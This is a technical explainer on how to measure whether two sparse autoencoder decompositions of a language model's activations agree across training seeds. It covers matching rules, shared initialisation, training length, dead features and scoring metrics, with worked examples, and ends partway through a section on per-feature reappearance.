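# Measuring agreement between two interpretability decompositions

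## What is being compared, and what counts as agreement

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to work out how a trained neural network computes its answers. Much of it relies on decompositions, methods that rewrite the network's internal state as a sum of simpler parts. Researchers call these parts features and hope that each one represents something a person can name. The training process that produces a list of features involves random choices, so running it twice can give two different lists. It is hard to tell whether the two lists agree, because "agree" can mean several things and the obvious checks can overstate or understate the agreement.

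### From an activation to a list of features

A language model processes text as tokens (words or pieces of words), passing each one through a stack of layers. At any point in the stack, the model's state for one token is a list of numbers called the activation. In GPT-2 small, an old and much-studied model, this list has 768 entries, and one can picture it as an arrow in 768-dimensional space.

Single entries of this list often have no clear meaning. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, describe one neuron in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Their explanation is superposition: the network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own direction, a particular mixture of many neurons. Directions can overlap without much confusion as long as only a few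 concepts are present at a time. To recover them, Bricken and colleagues wrote an activation $x$ as

$$x \approx b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

where $b$ is a constant vector, $d_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, and $f_i(x)$ is how strongly that feature fires on $x$. The sum is sparse, meaning that nearly all the $f_i(x)$ are zero for any one activation.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that learns such a sum. It has an encoder, which computes the strengths, and a decoder, which adds the directions back up:

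$$z = \text{ReLU}(W_{enc}(x - b) + b_{enc}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{dec}\,z + b$$

Each row of $W_{enc}$ is one feature's encoder direction and each column of $W_{dec}$ is its decoder direction. ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. Training shrinks the squared error between $x$ and $\hat{x}$, plus a penalty on the total strength of firing, which pushes most features towards silence. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, dropped the penalty in favour of a hard limit, an idea they took from earlier work:

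$$z = \text{TopK}(W_{enc}(x - b))$$

TopK keeps the $k$ largest values and sets the rest to zero. The dictionary is the full list of features, and its width is the number of features. Bricken and colleagues focused on a dictionary of 4,096 features, while the largest one that Gao and colleagues trained had 16 million.

A toy case shows the arithmetic. Let activations have three entries, let the dictionary hold four features, set $k = 2$ and the biases to zero, and use the same vectors for encoding and decoding:

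$$d_1 = (1,0,0),\quad d_2 = (0,1,0),\quad d_3 = (0,0,1),\quad d_4 = (0.6,\,0.8,\,0)$$

For the activation $(3,0,2)$, the encoder computes 3, 0, 2 and 1.8. TopK keeps the 3 and the 2, so the code is $(3,0,2,0)$. The decoder returns $3d_1 + 2d_3 = (3,0,2)$, which reconstructs the activation exactly from two of the four features.

The usual way to compare two directions is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them:

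$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

The cosine between two vectors is 1 when they point in the same direction, 0 when they are at right angles, and −1 when they point in opposite directions. It does not depend on their lengths. In the toy dictionary, $d_4$ has a cosine of 0.6 with $d_1$ and 0.8 with $d_2$.

### Differences that matter and differences that do not

Two decompositions can differ in the seed (the number that fixes a run's random choices), the training text, the width, the type of SAE, the layer or the model. Two SAEs trained on the same layer of the same model describe the same activations in the same coordinates, so we can compare their decoder directions directly. Separately trained models don't share coordinates, and their activations may have different numbers of dimensions. A cosine between decoder directions from SAEs on two such models is meaningless, so the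 comparison has to use something both models share, such as the texts on which features fire.

*Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders* (Song, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) studies the narrowest case, in which the data, architecture and settings are fixed and only the training randomness varies. Any real disagreement in that case comes from the randomness. If the widths also differ, the disagreement could come from either the randomness or the widths.

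Feature order is the simplest example of a difference that doesn't matter. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) illustrates this with a copy of a trained SAE that has its encoder rows in random order and its decoder columns rearranged to match. The copy computes the same function with the same features, yet its weights can look very different. If we reorder the toy dictionary as $d_3, d_1, d_4, d_2$, the activation $(3,0,2)$ gets the code $(2,3,0,0)$ and the output is unchanged. Comparing the two dictionaries position by position gives cosines of 0, 0, 0 and 0.8, an average of 0.2, even though they contain the same features. Pairing up the features first raises the average to 1.

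Positive scaling is almost as harmless. In a ReLU SAE, doubling a feature's decoder vector while halving its encoder row and bias leaves every output unchanged, because the feature fires half as strongly but adds twice as much per unit. Standard training removes this freedom by holding decoder vectors at length one, as Paulo and Belrose note, and cosine similarity does not depend on length. In a TopK SAE, however, features compete for the $k$ places, so rescaling can change which ones fire. Halving the encoder row of $d_1$ in the toy example lowers its value from 3 to 1.5, below 2 and 1.8, so $d_4$ fires in its place. Rescaling is therefore safe in a TopK SAE only after the selection.

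Whether the sign of a direction matters depends on the method. Where coefficients can be negative, as in independent component analysis (an older technique for separating mixed signals), $-2$ times $d$ equals $2$ times $-d$, so the sign carries no information. Most SAEs allow only non-negative coefficients, so features along $d$ and $-d$ push the activation in opposite directions, and no permitted rescaling turns one into the other. Song and colleagues nevertheless count dictionaries as equivalent up to order, scale and sign, and their score uses the absolute value of the cosine. This is too lenient for SAEs with non-negative coefficients, because two exactly opposed features would score a perfect 1. Checking the signed cosines of the matched pairs is an easy way to find out whether this matters in a given case.

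### Four things that "they agree" can mean

The strictest geometric claim is that the two dictionaries contain the same directions. Song and colleagues write it as $A' = APD$, where $A$ and $A'$ are the two decoder matrices, $P$ reorders the columns and $D$ rescales them. It is also the most convenient to test, because the test uses only the weights.

Another claim is that the features have the same firing patterns. Bricken and colleagues measure this by correlating the features' activations over a large sample of tokens. Features with similar directions need not fire on the same tokens, because an SAE's encoder determines when a feature fires and its decoder determines the direction it adds. In practice, features from the same model that match closely in direction mostly have similar firing patterns too. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues,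 2025) compared GPT-2 SAEs of 768 and 1,536 features. Among pairs with a decoder cosine above 0.5, direction accounted for 87% of the variance in activation similarity. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (Lim, Dasari and colleagues, 2026) examined features that recurred across seeds in SAEs for Pythia-70m. The median correlation between their activations was 0.90 for best matches and no higher than 0.03 for second-best matches. Neither result covers pairs that fail to match by direction, for which a separate comparison of firing patterns would be most informative.

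One can also claim that activating or removing matched features changes the model's predictions in the same way. Bricken and colleagues approximated this by how much each feature raises or lowers every possible next token. They found a pair of features from two different models whose firing had a correlation of 0.98 but whose effects were negatively correlated. Both features fire on "pone", an abbreviation of the journal name PLOS ONE in citations, and both predict the full stop that follows, which is the only token that either feature raises strongly. The negative correlation came from small weights on thousands of other tokens, which may not have mattered because those tokens were already implausible. So the features probably do the same job, which this crude measure of effect failed to detect.

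The loosest geometric claim is that the two sets of features span the same subspace, the set of all vectors one can build from them by weighted sums. This can hold when agreement on directions fails completely. Suppose one run learns four features along the axes of a four-dimensional region, and another learns

$$\tfrac12(1,1,1,1),\quad \tfrac12(1,1,-1,-1),\quad \tfrac12(1,-1,1,-1),\quad \tfrac12(1,-1,-1,1)$$

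Every cosine between the two sets is 0.5 or −0.5, well short of the 0.7 that many studies require for a match. Yet the two sets span exactly the same four dimensions. As Lim and colleagues point out, a subspace of two or more dimensions has no unique set of perpendicular axes. What normally lets an SAE choose between sets is sparsity: the vector $(1,0,0,0)$ takes one feature from the first run and all four from the second. If the data cluster along the axes, training should favour the axes. If the data show no such preference, the choice may fall to the seed. (Sharing a subspace does not guarantee equal reconstructions either. Some vectors need negative weights, which most SAEs forbid.)

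Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) constructed such a case in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They made artificial 32-dimensional activations, each the sum of eight true features from a set of 100. Eighty of the features pointed in general directions, and the other twenty all lay in a single plane. TopK SAEs trained from different seeds found the eighty almost every time. Features from the plane reappeared in another run only about a quarter of the time, although the subspace they spanned was more similar across seeds than expected by chance.

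Gerasimov and colleagues designed the artificial case to test an explanation for what they had already seen in 96 SAEs trained on GPT-2, where individual features almost never recurred across runs, but the region they occupied in one run could be predicted from another. The evidence from GPT-2 is weaker than that from the artificial case because, by their measure of effective dimension, the region takes up roughly 60% of the space, and two runs can share a region that large without agreeing closely. They also say they have not shown that every unstable feature arises this way.

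Curved concepts cause the same problem. Activations for the days of the week lie around a loop. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) show in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* that an SAE can represent such a shape with a small group of features that spans all of it, or with many local features that each respond to one stretch. Two runs could divide the loop at different places and both be right, even though their features would differ in direction and firing pattern.

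### False replication and false failure

A comparison can go wrong in two ways. A false replication is a high score for decompositions that do not agree, as when the absolute value of the cosine gives a pair of opposed features the maximum score. A false failure is a low score for decompositions that found the same thing, such as the 0.2 for the shuffled copy.

A match rate of zero for the two sets of four features above is correct as a measure of whether their directions agree, but it would be wrong to conclude from it that the two runs picked up different information from the model. Researchers should therefore state which kind of agreement they are measuring before they give a number.

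### Do features belong to the model or to the training run?

Bricken and colleagues asked whether models are in some fundamental sense composed of features, or whether features are a convenient description after the fact. They stayed agnostic, though they thought the recurrence of features across models suggested that features exist beyond any single model. The question matters in practice because some researchers hope to list every feature in a model and use the list to check safety properties, for example that the model will never lie. If the list changes with the seed, failing to find a worrying feature in one dictionary is poor evidence that the model lacks it. Steering a model by its features, or deleting them, is also less reliable if another run would have produced different ones.

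Agreement matters even more when findings are transferred between models. Lan and colleagues (2024) hypothesise in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Universal Feature Spaces Across Large Language Models* that the feature spaces of different models are similar up to a rotation-like transformation, even where individual features differ. If so, a steering vector found in one model might work in another.

Agreement between seeds rules out the seed as the source of a feature. The feature could still come from the training data or the SAE method, because a method with a consistent bias would produce the same artefact with every seed. Bricken and colleagues concede this when they say that recurring features, if they come from the learning process, do so "in some consistent way".

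The ambitious view is that a canonical list of features exists. Leask and colleagues define such a list as unique, complete (nothing missing) and atomic (nothing divisible into smaller parts). Bricken and colleagues conjectured that a dictionary of unlimited size would return an idealised set of "true features", which smaller dictionaries summarise more coarsely. Song and colleagues prove that two TopK SAEs must have the same dictionary, up to order and scaling, if both reconstruct the data essentially perfectly, their encoders recover any sparse code from its decoded vector, and the data are varied enough.

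The theorem guarantees uniqueness when the data are "varied enough", which here means a particular set of $k\binom{n}{k}^2$ examples, where $n$ is the width and $k$ is the number of features active at a time. With 16,384 features and 20 active, that number has more than 130 digits. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so real runs may well agree on far less data, though the theorem doesn't guarantee it. Song and colleagues therefore treat high agreement on real models as evidence of approximate consistency only. They found high agreement for TopK SAEs, with an average matched cosine of about 0.80.

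The opposing view is that an SAE gives one useful decomposition among several. Paulo and Belrose, who found that two seeds shared only 30% of features in their largest test, call the result a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of activation space. Leask and colleagues instead dispute that SAE features are complete and atomic. Adding certain features from a larger SAE to a smaller one improved its reconstructions, which showed that the smaller SAE was incomplete. They also trained a second SAE on the decoder directions of the first, and it split a feature for Albert Einstein into parts such as scientists, famous people and German. Sparsity encourages such compounds because a single "blue square" feature can replace two active features, "blue" and "square". The second SAE explained only about 55% of the variance in the decoder directions, so the splitting was partial.

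In *The strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*, Lewis Smith (2024) considers the claim that models represent many features as directions well supported, and the claim that they represent essentially everything that way much more speculative. He later thought he should have been more confident that the second claim is wrong.

Song and colleagues reply that even a pragmatic decomposition is more useful to science if its parts are stable. This seems right, because someone who has given up on a canonical list still needs to know whether a finding will survive retraining. The two views also lead to different expectations. If an unlimited dictionary would return the true features, widening the dictionary should eventually make runs agree more. Paulo and Belrose found the opposite over the range they tested, with wider SAEs sharing a smaller fraction of their features. They also found that longer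 training raises the overlap, so at least some of the disagreement between two runs may come from stopping them too early.

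## Choosing the two runs: shared starting points and training length

An agreement score can depend largely on which weights the two runs start from and how long they train. Runs that start from the same weights can produce similar dictionaries simply because neither moved far, in which case the agreement is a false replication. Stopping both runs early can also produce a false failure, because their dictionaries can look unrelated even though both were converging on the same features.

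### What to change between the runs

A new seed changes different things in different studies. Paulo and Belrose gave each SAE new starting weights but showed all of them the same data in the same order. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) does the same with ten GPT-2 runs. In *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024), the seed sets both the starting weights and the text samples. When both change, high agreement covers more sources of variation, but low agreement is harder to explain because either change could be the cause.

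The right design depends on the claim. Everything that the table does not mention should stay the same.

| To test whether features depend on | Change | Compare the score with |
|---|---|---|
| the starting weights | starting weights | the chance level |
| the order of the data | starting weights and data order | pairs with new starting weights only |
| the training text | starting weights and text | pairs with new starting weights only |
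| the width | starting weights and width | pairs of equal width, at each width |

Every row includes new starting weights because two runs that differ only in training text would start from the same weights, and that alone could produce a high score. To isolate the effect of the text, the last column compares pairs with new weights to pairs with new weights and new text. If the first group agrees on 40% of features and the second on 25%, the drop of 15 points is due to the text.

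Unequal widths also limit how high some scores can go. If one dictionary has 2,048 features and the other has 16,384, a one-to-one matching can pair at most 12.5% of the larger dictionary's features, however well the two agree.

Two runs are enough for a rough overall score, but not for deciding which features are stable. In Paulo and Belrose's main test on Pythia-160M, a small open language model, two SAEs shared 42% of their features, so 58% had no counterpart. When they compared an SAE with eight others, only about 35% of its features had no counterpart in any of them. Many features missing from one rerun turn up in another.

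### Shared starting weights

The SAE training loss has many local optima (solutions that no small change improves), and different starting weights can lead to different ones. Paulo and Belrose attribute the disagreement between seeds to this. Two runs with the same starting weights are therefore more likely to end up close together.

Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, measured how much more two runs overlap when they share starting weights. Li trained eight SAEs on Pythia-70M, each with 16,384 features and 32 active at a time. Six had different starting weights, the other two shared theirs, and every run shuffled the data differently. Li then calculated the share of features in one SAE that had a counterpart in another with an absolute cosine above 0.9, allowing several features to have the same counterpart. After training on 200 million activations,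 the overlap at layer 3 averaged 0.198 for pairs with different starting weights and was 0.300, about 50% higher, for the pair with shared weights.

The pair with shared weights began with identical dictionaries, so its overlap fell during training, while the overlap between the other runs rose from almost nothing. The remaining gap of 0.10 is a rough measure of how much the starting point still mattered at the end, because it rests on a single pair with shared weights. Li also shuffled the data only within blocks of a million activations, and a bigger change in the data might have lowered that pair's overlap further.

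Shared starting points matter for work on Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's public collection of SAEs for the Gemma 2 language models. Paulo and Belrose report that, according to DeepMind's interpretability team, every SAE in the collection was initialised with the same random seed. Matrices of the same shape would then normally start with the same numbers, even in SAEs for different layers.

*Mechanistic Permutability* (2024) used these SAEs to match features between layers of Gemma 2 from their weights alone. Neighbouring layers have similar activations because each layer adds its output to a running total. Two SAEs that start from the same weights and train on similar activations tend to develop similar features at the same index, which makes the features easy to match. Paulo and Belrose conclude that the paper's positive results probably depend on the shared seed.

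The running total gives a good reason to expect features to persist from one layer to the next. But we can't tell from the matching results how many do until someone repeats the experiments with a different seed for each layer. The same doubt applies to the finding in *Mechanistic Permutability* that matching works best at an intermediate sparsity and gets harder with more than 100 active features, because SAEs with different sparsity may have moved different distances from their shared starting point.

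### The PaliGemma 2 check

A stability check on PaliGemma 2, a Google model that takes images as well as text, is a clearer case. In *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control*, Batra, Naghashyar and colleagues (2026) looked for features that multimodal training had changed. They retrained their SAEs at eight layers, "varying only the seed and the data ordering", and compared features with the same index in the two runs. The mean cosine was 0.93, and over 99.5% of features had their best match at the same index in the other run. They present this as evidence that the dictionary is reproducible across seeds.

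Feature order is arbitrary, so independently initialised runs would not put matching features at the same indices. The indices match here because of the training procedure. Batra and colleagues start each SAE from the Gemma Scope dictionary for the same layer of Gemma 2, the language model inside PaliGemma 2. They don't say separately how the retrained SAEs were initialised, but if only the seed and the data order changed, both runs began from the same dictionary. They also compared their finished SAEs with that dictionary, and none of the roughly 426,000 features had its best match at a different index.

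A little geometry shows how easily a shared start produces a cosine of 0.93. Suppose a feature starts in direction $b$, and each run moves it until its cosine with $b$ is $c$. With all vectors of length one, the two final directions are

$$u = c\,b + \sqrt{1-c^2}\;r, \qquad v = c\,b + \sqrt{1-c^2}\;r'$$

where $r$ and $r'$ are the directions of movement, at right angles to $b$. Their cosine is

$$u \cdot v = c^2 + (1-c^2)\,(r \cdot r')$$

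If the two runs move the feature in unrelated directions, $r \cdot r'$ is close to zero and the cosine is about $c^2$. When each run moves the feature by 15 degrees, $c = 0.966$ and $c^2 = 0.93$. So two runs could score 0.93 even if none of their changes to the dictionary were reproducible.

The two runs probably had some of these changes in common. A quarter of the PaliGemma 2 features ended with a cosine below 0.881 to their starting direction. If the runs had moved them in unrelated directions, at least a quarter of the cosines between runs should also have been below 0.881, but only about 16% were below even 0.9. This comparison is approximate because the cosines to the starting direction cover all 26 layers and those between runs cover only eight. The check therefore supports only the claim that training from the Gemma Scope dictionary changes it in a fairly repeatable way. It is not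 evidence that a run from fresh weights would find the same features.

Batra and colleagues trained some SAEs from random weights on a different model, LLaVA-MORE. They removed the ten features that seemed most specific to spatial questions, one at a time, and measured the model's accuracy on those questions. Removing features from the SAE initialised from a public dictionary for the underlying Llama model lowered accuracy by 10.1 points on average. Removing features from the randomly initialised SAE made almost no difference. This suggests that a fresh run would not have found the same useful features, though the randomly initialised SAE also had the worst reconstruction and may just have needed more training.

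Agreement between fresh runs can be very low. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) reports on two SAEs for Gemma 3 4B that differed only in their initialisation seed. 4.81% of features recurred with both encoder and decoder cosines above 0.7. These SAEs had 262,144 features, 16 times as many as those for PaliGemma 2, and were trained on activations from a different part of a different model, so the figures aren't directly comparable. About three quarters of the recurring features lined up with a single neuron of the model. Features that lined up with a single neuron recurred 83.4% of the time, compared with 1.2% for the rest, possibly because the model's neurons are the same in both runs.

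### A cheap test for a shared start

The order of features gives a simple way to detect a shared start. If two runs have independent starting weights, a feature's best match is equally likely to be at any index. With $F$ features, each has a $1/F$ chance of matching its own index, so the expected number that do is

$$F \times \frac{1}{F} = 1$$

This holds at any width, however well the dictionaries agree. With one-to-one matching, the probability of ten or more is about one in nine million. The PaliGemma 2 runs had about 16,310 out of 16,384.

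The test takes one line of code once the matching is done, and it works on public SAEs whose training records are incomplete. Two independent runs can also produce a high count if their SAE method deliberately orders features, for instance by training the first few to reconstruct as much as possible on their own. A low count is less informative, because someone may have reordered the features after training, or started both runs from the same dictionary in different orders.

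### Stopping too early

Independent runs start with unrelated features, so their overlap has to grow during training. Li's curve had reached only 0.198 when training ended, although the SAEs reconstructed the activations almost equally well. At layer 3, all eight SAEs left between 10.90% and 10.94% of the variance unexplained.

Liu's *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning* tracked reconstruction and agreement between seeds separately, using a small transformer trained to do arithmetic modulo 113. It measured agreement by the mean maximum cosine, which is the average, over the features in one dictionary, of each feature's highest cosine with any feature in the other. Reconstruction stopped improving by epoch 20 (an epoch is one pass through the data), but agreement kept rising for more than 1,000 epochs and levelled off at 0.73, which is 2.44 times the value for random dictionaries.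 Stopping when the loss flattened would have given about a fiftieth of the training that agreement needed to level off.

*Reconstruction Converges Before Decoder Reproducibility in Sparse Autoencoders* reports the most extreme case of this pattern. In runs with little compute, reconstruction could appear to have converged while the similarity of decoder directions was still within 1.5% of the random level. Longer training raised that similarity, but agreement in firing patterns and in function lagged behind. A plateau in direction similarity is therefore not enough to show that two runs have trained long enough to compare when their features fire or what they do.

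One likely reason for the delay is that rare features take longer to learn and have little effect on the loss. In Li's runs, 32 features fired on each of 200 million activations, so the average feature fired about 390,000 times. A feature that fires once in a million activations would have fired only 200 times. Gerasimov and colleagues found that features that almost never reappeared across seeds fired on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for features that almost always reappeared. Removing the unstable features barely affected reconstruction.

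The number of distinct activations matters as well as the number of training steps. Li also trained SAEs on a sample of only 12,288 activations, repeated about 2,700 times. The overlap between seeds was 0.0034 for dictionaries of 2,048 features and 0.000037 for dictionaries of 16,384, which is less than one shared feature per pair. The larger SAEs had more features than distinct activations to learn from. Even counting repeats, these runs were only about a sixth as long as the main ones, so not all of the difference in overlap is due to the small sample.

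Short training can also make width look like the cause of disagreement. At a fixed training length and a fixed number of active features, doubling the width halves the number of times the average feature fires. Li's narrower SAEs, with 2,048 features, were trained on half as much data as the wide ones and reached an overlap of 0.307. But their average feature had fired about 1.2 million times, three times as many as in the wide SAEs.

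Liu tested dictionary widths from 1.3 to 10 times the effective rank of the activations (roughly, the number of dimensions they use) on Pythia-410M. With enough training, all of them reached 4.3 to 4.7 times the random level, and an apparent limit on the width of stable dictionaries disappeared. (These multiples can't be compared with the 2.44 above, because the random level is lower in spaces with more dimensions.) Liu's result casts some doubt on Paulo and Belrose's finding, obtained with a fixed amount of training data, that wider dictionaries share a smaller fraction of their features. It doesn't overturn that finding, because an average cosine can stay the same while the share of features above a threshold falls.

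### Dead features and the denominator

A dead feature is one that has stopped firing. It gets little or no training signal, so its decoder direction may stay close to where it was when it died. Whether this raises or lowers an agreement score depends on the starting weights.

If two dictionaries each have 10,000 features, 2,000 of them dead, and 4,000 live features match, the match rate is 40% of all features or 50% of live ones. When the runs have independent starting weights, the dead features are close to random directions and only lower the rate over all features. But if the runs shared their starting weights and the same 2,000 features died before moving far, those features match too. The rate over all features then rises to 60%, and a third of the matches are between dead features.

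Leaving out dead features solves both problems, but the match rate then no longer reflects how much of the dictionary is in use. That amount varied widely across the GPT-2 runs in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*. Under standard settings, a median of 2,864 features were alive. A different initialisation method cut that to 2,106, and doubling the width raised it by only 69%. One training variant left just 53 features alive, and even perfect agreement among those would be weak evidence about the method.

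Papers also define "dead" features differently. Li calls a feature dead if it has not fired in the last 10 million activations, but computes the overlap over every feature that fired at least once during training. The difference hardly matters in the main runs, where at most three of 16,384 features were dead at any recorded checkpoint. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) uses only the weights, counting a feature as alive if the cosine between its encoder and decoder directions is above 0.1. Most of the cosines were far above or far below this threshold, so its exact value made little difference.

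A live feature can still be redundant. In one set of Pythia-160M results from *Beyond SAEs* (2026), a method called MP-SAE had no dead features but 874 duplicates, which left 72% of the dictionary usable. A standard TopK SAE of the same width had 15 duplicates.

Some training recipes revive dead features by giving them new weights, which can produce false replication. Liu found that this resampling raised the mean maximum cosine to 0.888 at epoch 10, after which it fell below the level of runs without resampling. This is possibly because common versions of the technique point revived features at inputs that the SAE reconstructs badly. Two runs that reconstruct the same inputs badly would then get similar new features before those features had been trained.

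### Checklist

1. State what the seed controls: the starting weights, the data order, the choice of data, or several of these.
2. Give each run its own random starting weights. Two runs from one pretrained dictionary share a start, and so may public SAEs from one collection.
3. Count how many features have their best match at their own index. Expect about one, and look for a shared start if there are many more.
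4. If there is enough compute, add one pair that shares its starting weights on purpose. The gap between its score and the others shows how much the start still matters.
5. Save checkpoints and plot agreement against training length, using the kind of agreement that the claim is about. If the curve is still rising at the end, say so.
6. Report the number of distinct activations, the number of passes over them and the average number of firings per feature, above all when comparing widths.
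7. If the recipe revives dead features, measure agreement well after the last revival.
8. Give the number of live features in each run and the rule for counting them, with the match rate over live features and over the whole dictionary.
9. Train more than two runs before calling any particular feature stable or unstable.

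## Matching features by direction

The simplest way to compare two SAEs trained on the same activations is to compute the cosines between their decoder directions. Researchers choose pairs of features from the full table of cosines and then reduce the cosines of those pairs to a single score. Both steps have several common versions, and the same two SAEs can score high with one version and low with another.

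### Choosing the pairs

Let $C_{ij}$ be the cosine between feature $i$ of dictionary $A$ and feature $j$ of dictionary $B$. Nearest-neighbour matching gives each feature in $A$ its most similar counterpart in $B$. Averaging those cosines over the $F$ features of $A$ gives the mean maximum cosine:

$$\text{MMC}(A \to B) = \frac{1}{F}\sum_{i=1}^{F} \max_j C_{ij}$$

Several features can share a partner under this rule. One-to-one matching does not allow this and uses the pairing with the highest total cosine. The Hungarian algorithm finds that pairing without trying every possibility, and its running time grows with the cube of the dictionary width. Song and colleagues needed a few hours on a multi-core processor to match dictionaries of 65,536 features.

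Three features on each side are enough to make the two rules disagree:

| | $b_1$ | $b_2$ | $b_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a_1$ | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| $a_2$ | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| $a_3$ | 0.10 | 0.75 | 0.50 |

Under nearest-neighbour matching, $a_1$ and $a_2$ both match $b_1$, and $a_3$ matches $b_2$. The mean maximum cosine is $(0.95 + 0.80 + 0.75)/3 = 0.83$. All three cosines pass the usual threshold of 0.7, so the match rate is 100%.

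For one-to-one matching there are six pairings to consider:

| Partners of $a_1, a_2, a_3$ | Cosines | Total | Pairs above 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $b_1, b_2, b_3$ | 0.95, 0.50, 0.50 | 1.95 | 1 |
| $b_1, b_3, b_2$ | 0.95, 0.20, 0.75 | 1.90 | 2 |
| $b_3, b_1, b_2$ | 0.10, 0.80, 0.75 | 1.65 | 2 |
| $b_2, b_1, b_3$ | 0.20, 0.80, 0.50 | 1.50 | 1 |
| $b_3, b_2, b_1$ | 0.10, 0.50, 0.10 | 0.70 | 0 |
| $b_2, b_3, b_1$ | 0.20, 0.20, 0.10 | 0.50 | 0 |

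The algorithm chooses the first pairing, which has a mean cosine of 0.65 and a match rate of 33%. This separates a good pair, $a_3$ and $b_2$, because the algorithm maximises total similarity without using the threshold. The second pairing has twice as many matches, and its total similarity is only 0.05 lower.

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, avoid this problem by finding the largest set of one-to-one pairs above the threshold, which here gives 67%. Their stricter "exclusive" count accepts a pair only if neither feature has any other partner above the threshold. Only the pair $a_3$ and $b_2$ qualifies, so the rate is 33% again, but from a different pair.

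Nearest-neighbour scores also depend on which dictionary the search starts from. When it starts from $B$, the best cosines are 0.95, 0.75 and 0.50, so the mean falls from 0.83 to 0.73 and the match rate from 100% to 67%. Averaging the scores from both searches removes this dependence.

Real dictionaries of equal width seldom have this much competition for partners. Paulo and Belrose found that the two rules matched essentially the same share of features. Gerasimov and colleagues found that, in GPT-2 SAEs, 97.8% of the features matched by either rule were matched by both. Peng and colleagues compared SAEs trained on different texts and got match rates of 26–59% with the largest one-to-one matching and 25–57% with the exclusive count.

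The choice should matter more for dictionaries of unequal width and for those with many near-duplicates, such as the MP-SAE, which has 874. Calculating both scores takes little compute, and a large gap between them means many features share their closest match with others.

### Checking the encoder as well

A feature's encoder direction usually starts as a copy of its decoder direction, but training can make the two differ. Paulo and Belrose therefore compute one Hungarian matching from the decoders and another from the encoders. They count a feature as shared only if both matchings pair it with the same feature and both cosines are at least 0.7. In their main pair of SAEs, features with the same partner in both matchings had an average cosine of 0.72, compared with 0.33 for the rest.

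This rule produced the 42% and 30% overlaps given earlier. The 42% is for two SAEs with 32,768 features each, trained on 8 billion tokens using the output of Pythia-160M's sixth MLP (a block of neurons inside each layer). The 30% is for two SAEs with 131,000 features each on Llama 3 8B, a much larger language model.

The strict rule can give a far lower score than a decoder-only rule. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* reports several measures for the same SAEs, trained on images of handwritten digits. With a common training set-up and no weight penalty, the mean maximum cosine was 0.48 and 48% of features had a nearest neighbour above 0.7, but only 1.7% were shared under the strict rule. For SAEs on Pythia-70M, the match rate was under 10% and the strict rate was under 2%. Adding a penalty on large weights raised these rates to about 50% and 35% of live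 features.

The drop from 48% to 1.7% could come partly from forbidding shared partners and partly from including the encoder, and the published figures don't separate the two effects. The encoder determines when a feature fires, so if including it caused the drop, the 48% would overstate how many features fire on the same inputs. It would still be a fair measure of how many decoder directions agree.

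### The mean cosine of a matching

Song and colleagues use no threshold. Their score, the pairwise dictionary mean correlation coefficient (PW-MCC), is the mean absolute cosine over the best one-to-one matching:

$$\text{PW-MCC}(A, A') = \max_{\pi}\; \frac{1}{F}\sum_{i=1}^{F} \frac{|a_i \cdot a'_{\pi(i)}|}{\|a_i\|\,\|a'_{\pi(i)}\|}$$

Here $\pi$ ranges over all ways of pairing the $F$ features of one dictionary with those of the other. With more than two runs, the score is the average over all pairs of runs.

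The study compared seven types of SAE, each trained on layer 8 of Pythia-160M with 16,384 features and 500 million tokens. TopK SAEs and a close variant, BatchTopK, had the highest PW-MCC, at about 0.80 for TopK. However, the study used the training settings that gave each type its highest PW-MCC. The 0.80 is therefore what a TopK SAE can reach when tuned for agreement, and one tuned for something else might score lower.

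A mean says little about how many features match. If a share $s$ of pairs has cosines of at least $t$, the mean $M$ can be at most $s + (1-s)t$, so

$$s \geq \frac{M - t}{1 - t}$$

With a threshold of 0.7, a PW-MCC of 0.80 is compatible with any match rate from a third ($0.1/0.3$) to 100%. The rate is 100% if, for instance, every pair has a cosine of exactly 0.80.

Song and colleagues also tested whether features with similar directions have similar meanings. They had a language model describe each feature from the texts that activate it, then had a model rate the similarity of the two descriptions in a matched pair from 1 to 10. The ratings are averages over 20 sampled pairs in each range.

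| Cosine of the pair | Similarity of descriptions | Share of all pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.07 to 0.11 | 1.7 | 0.2% |
| 0.11 to 0.20 | 2.2 | 2% |
| 0.20 to 0.34 | 3.3 | 6% |
| 0.34 to 0.58 | 4.1 | 9% |
| 0.58 to 1 | 8.3 | 83% |

Pairs with high cosines clearly tend to have similar descriptions. But the top range holds 83% of all pairs, so the table can't show whether a pair at 0.65 is as good as one at 0.95, or support any particular threshold above 0.58.

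Features without a match can still be meaningful. As an example, Paulo and Belrose picked a feature in their first SAE that fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. A model given only that description could tell which texts activated the feature with an accuracy of 0.865, yet the feature had a cosine similarity of 0.10 with its partner in the second SAE. On average, though, features that recurred in more seeds had descriptions that better predicted when they fired.

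### Reappearance over many seeds

With many runs, each feature can have its own score. Gerasimov and colleagues take one SAE as the anchor and count how often each of its features has a close counterpart in the $N$ others:

$$\hat p_i = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\left\{\max_j \cos\left(e_i^{(0)}, e_j^{(k)}\right) \geq 0.7\right\}$$

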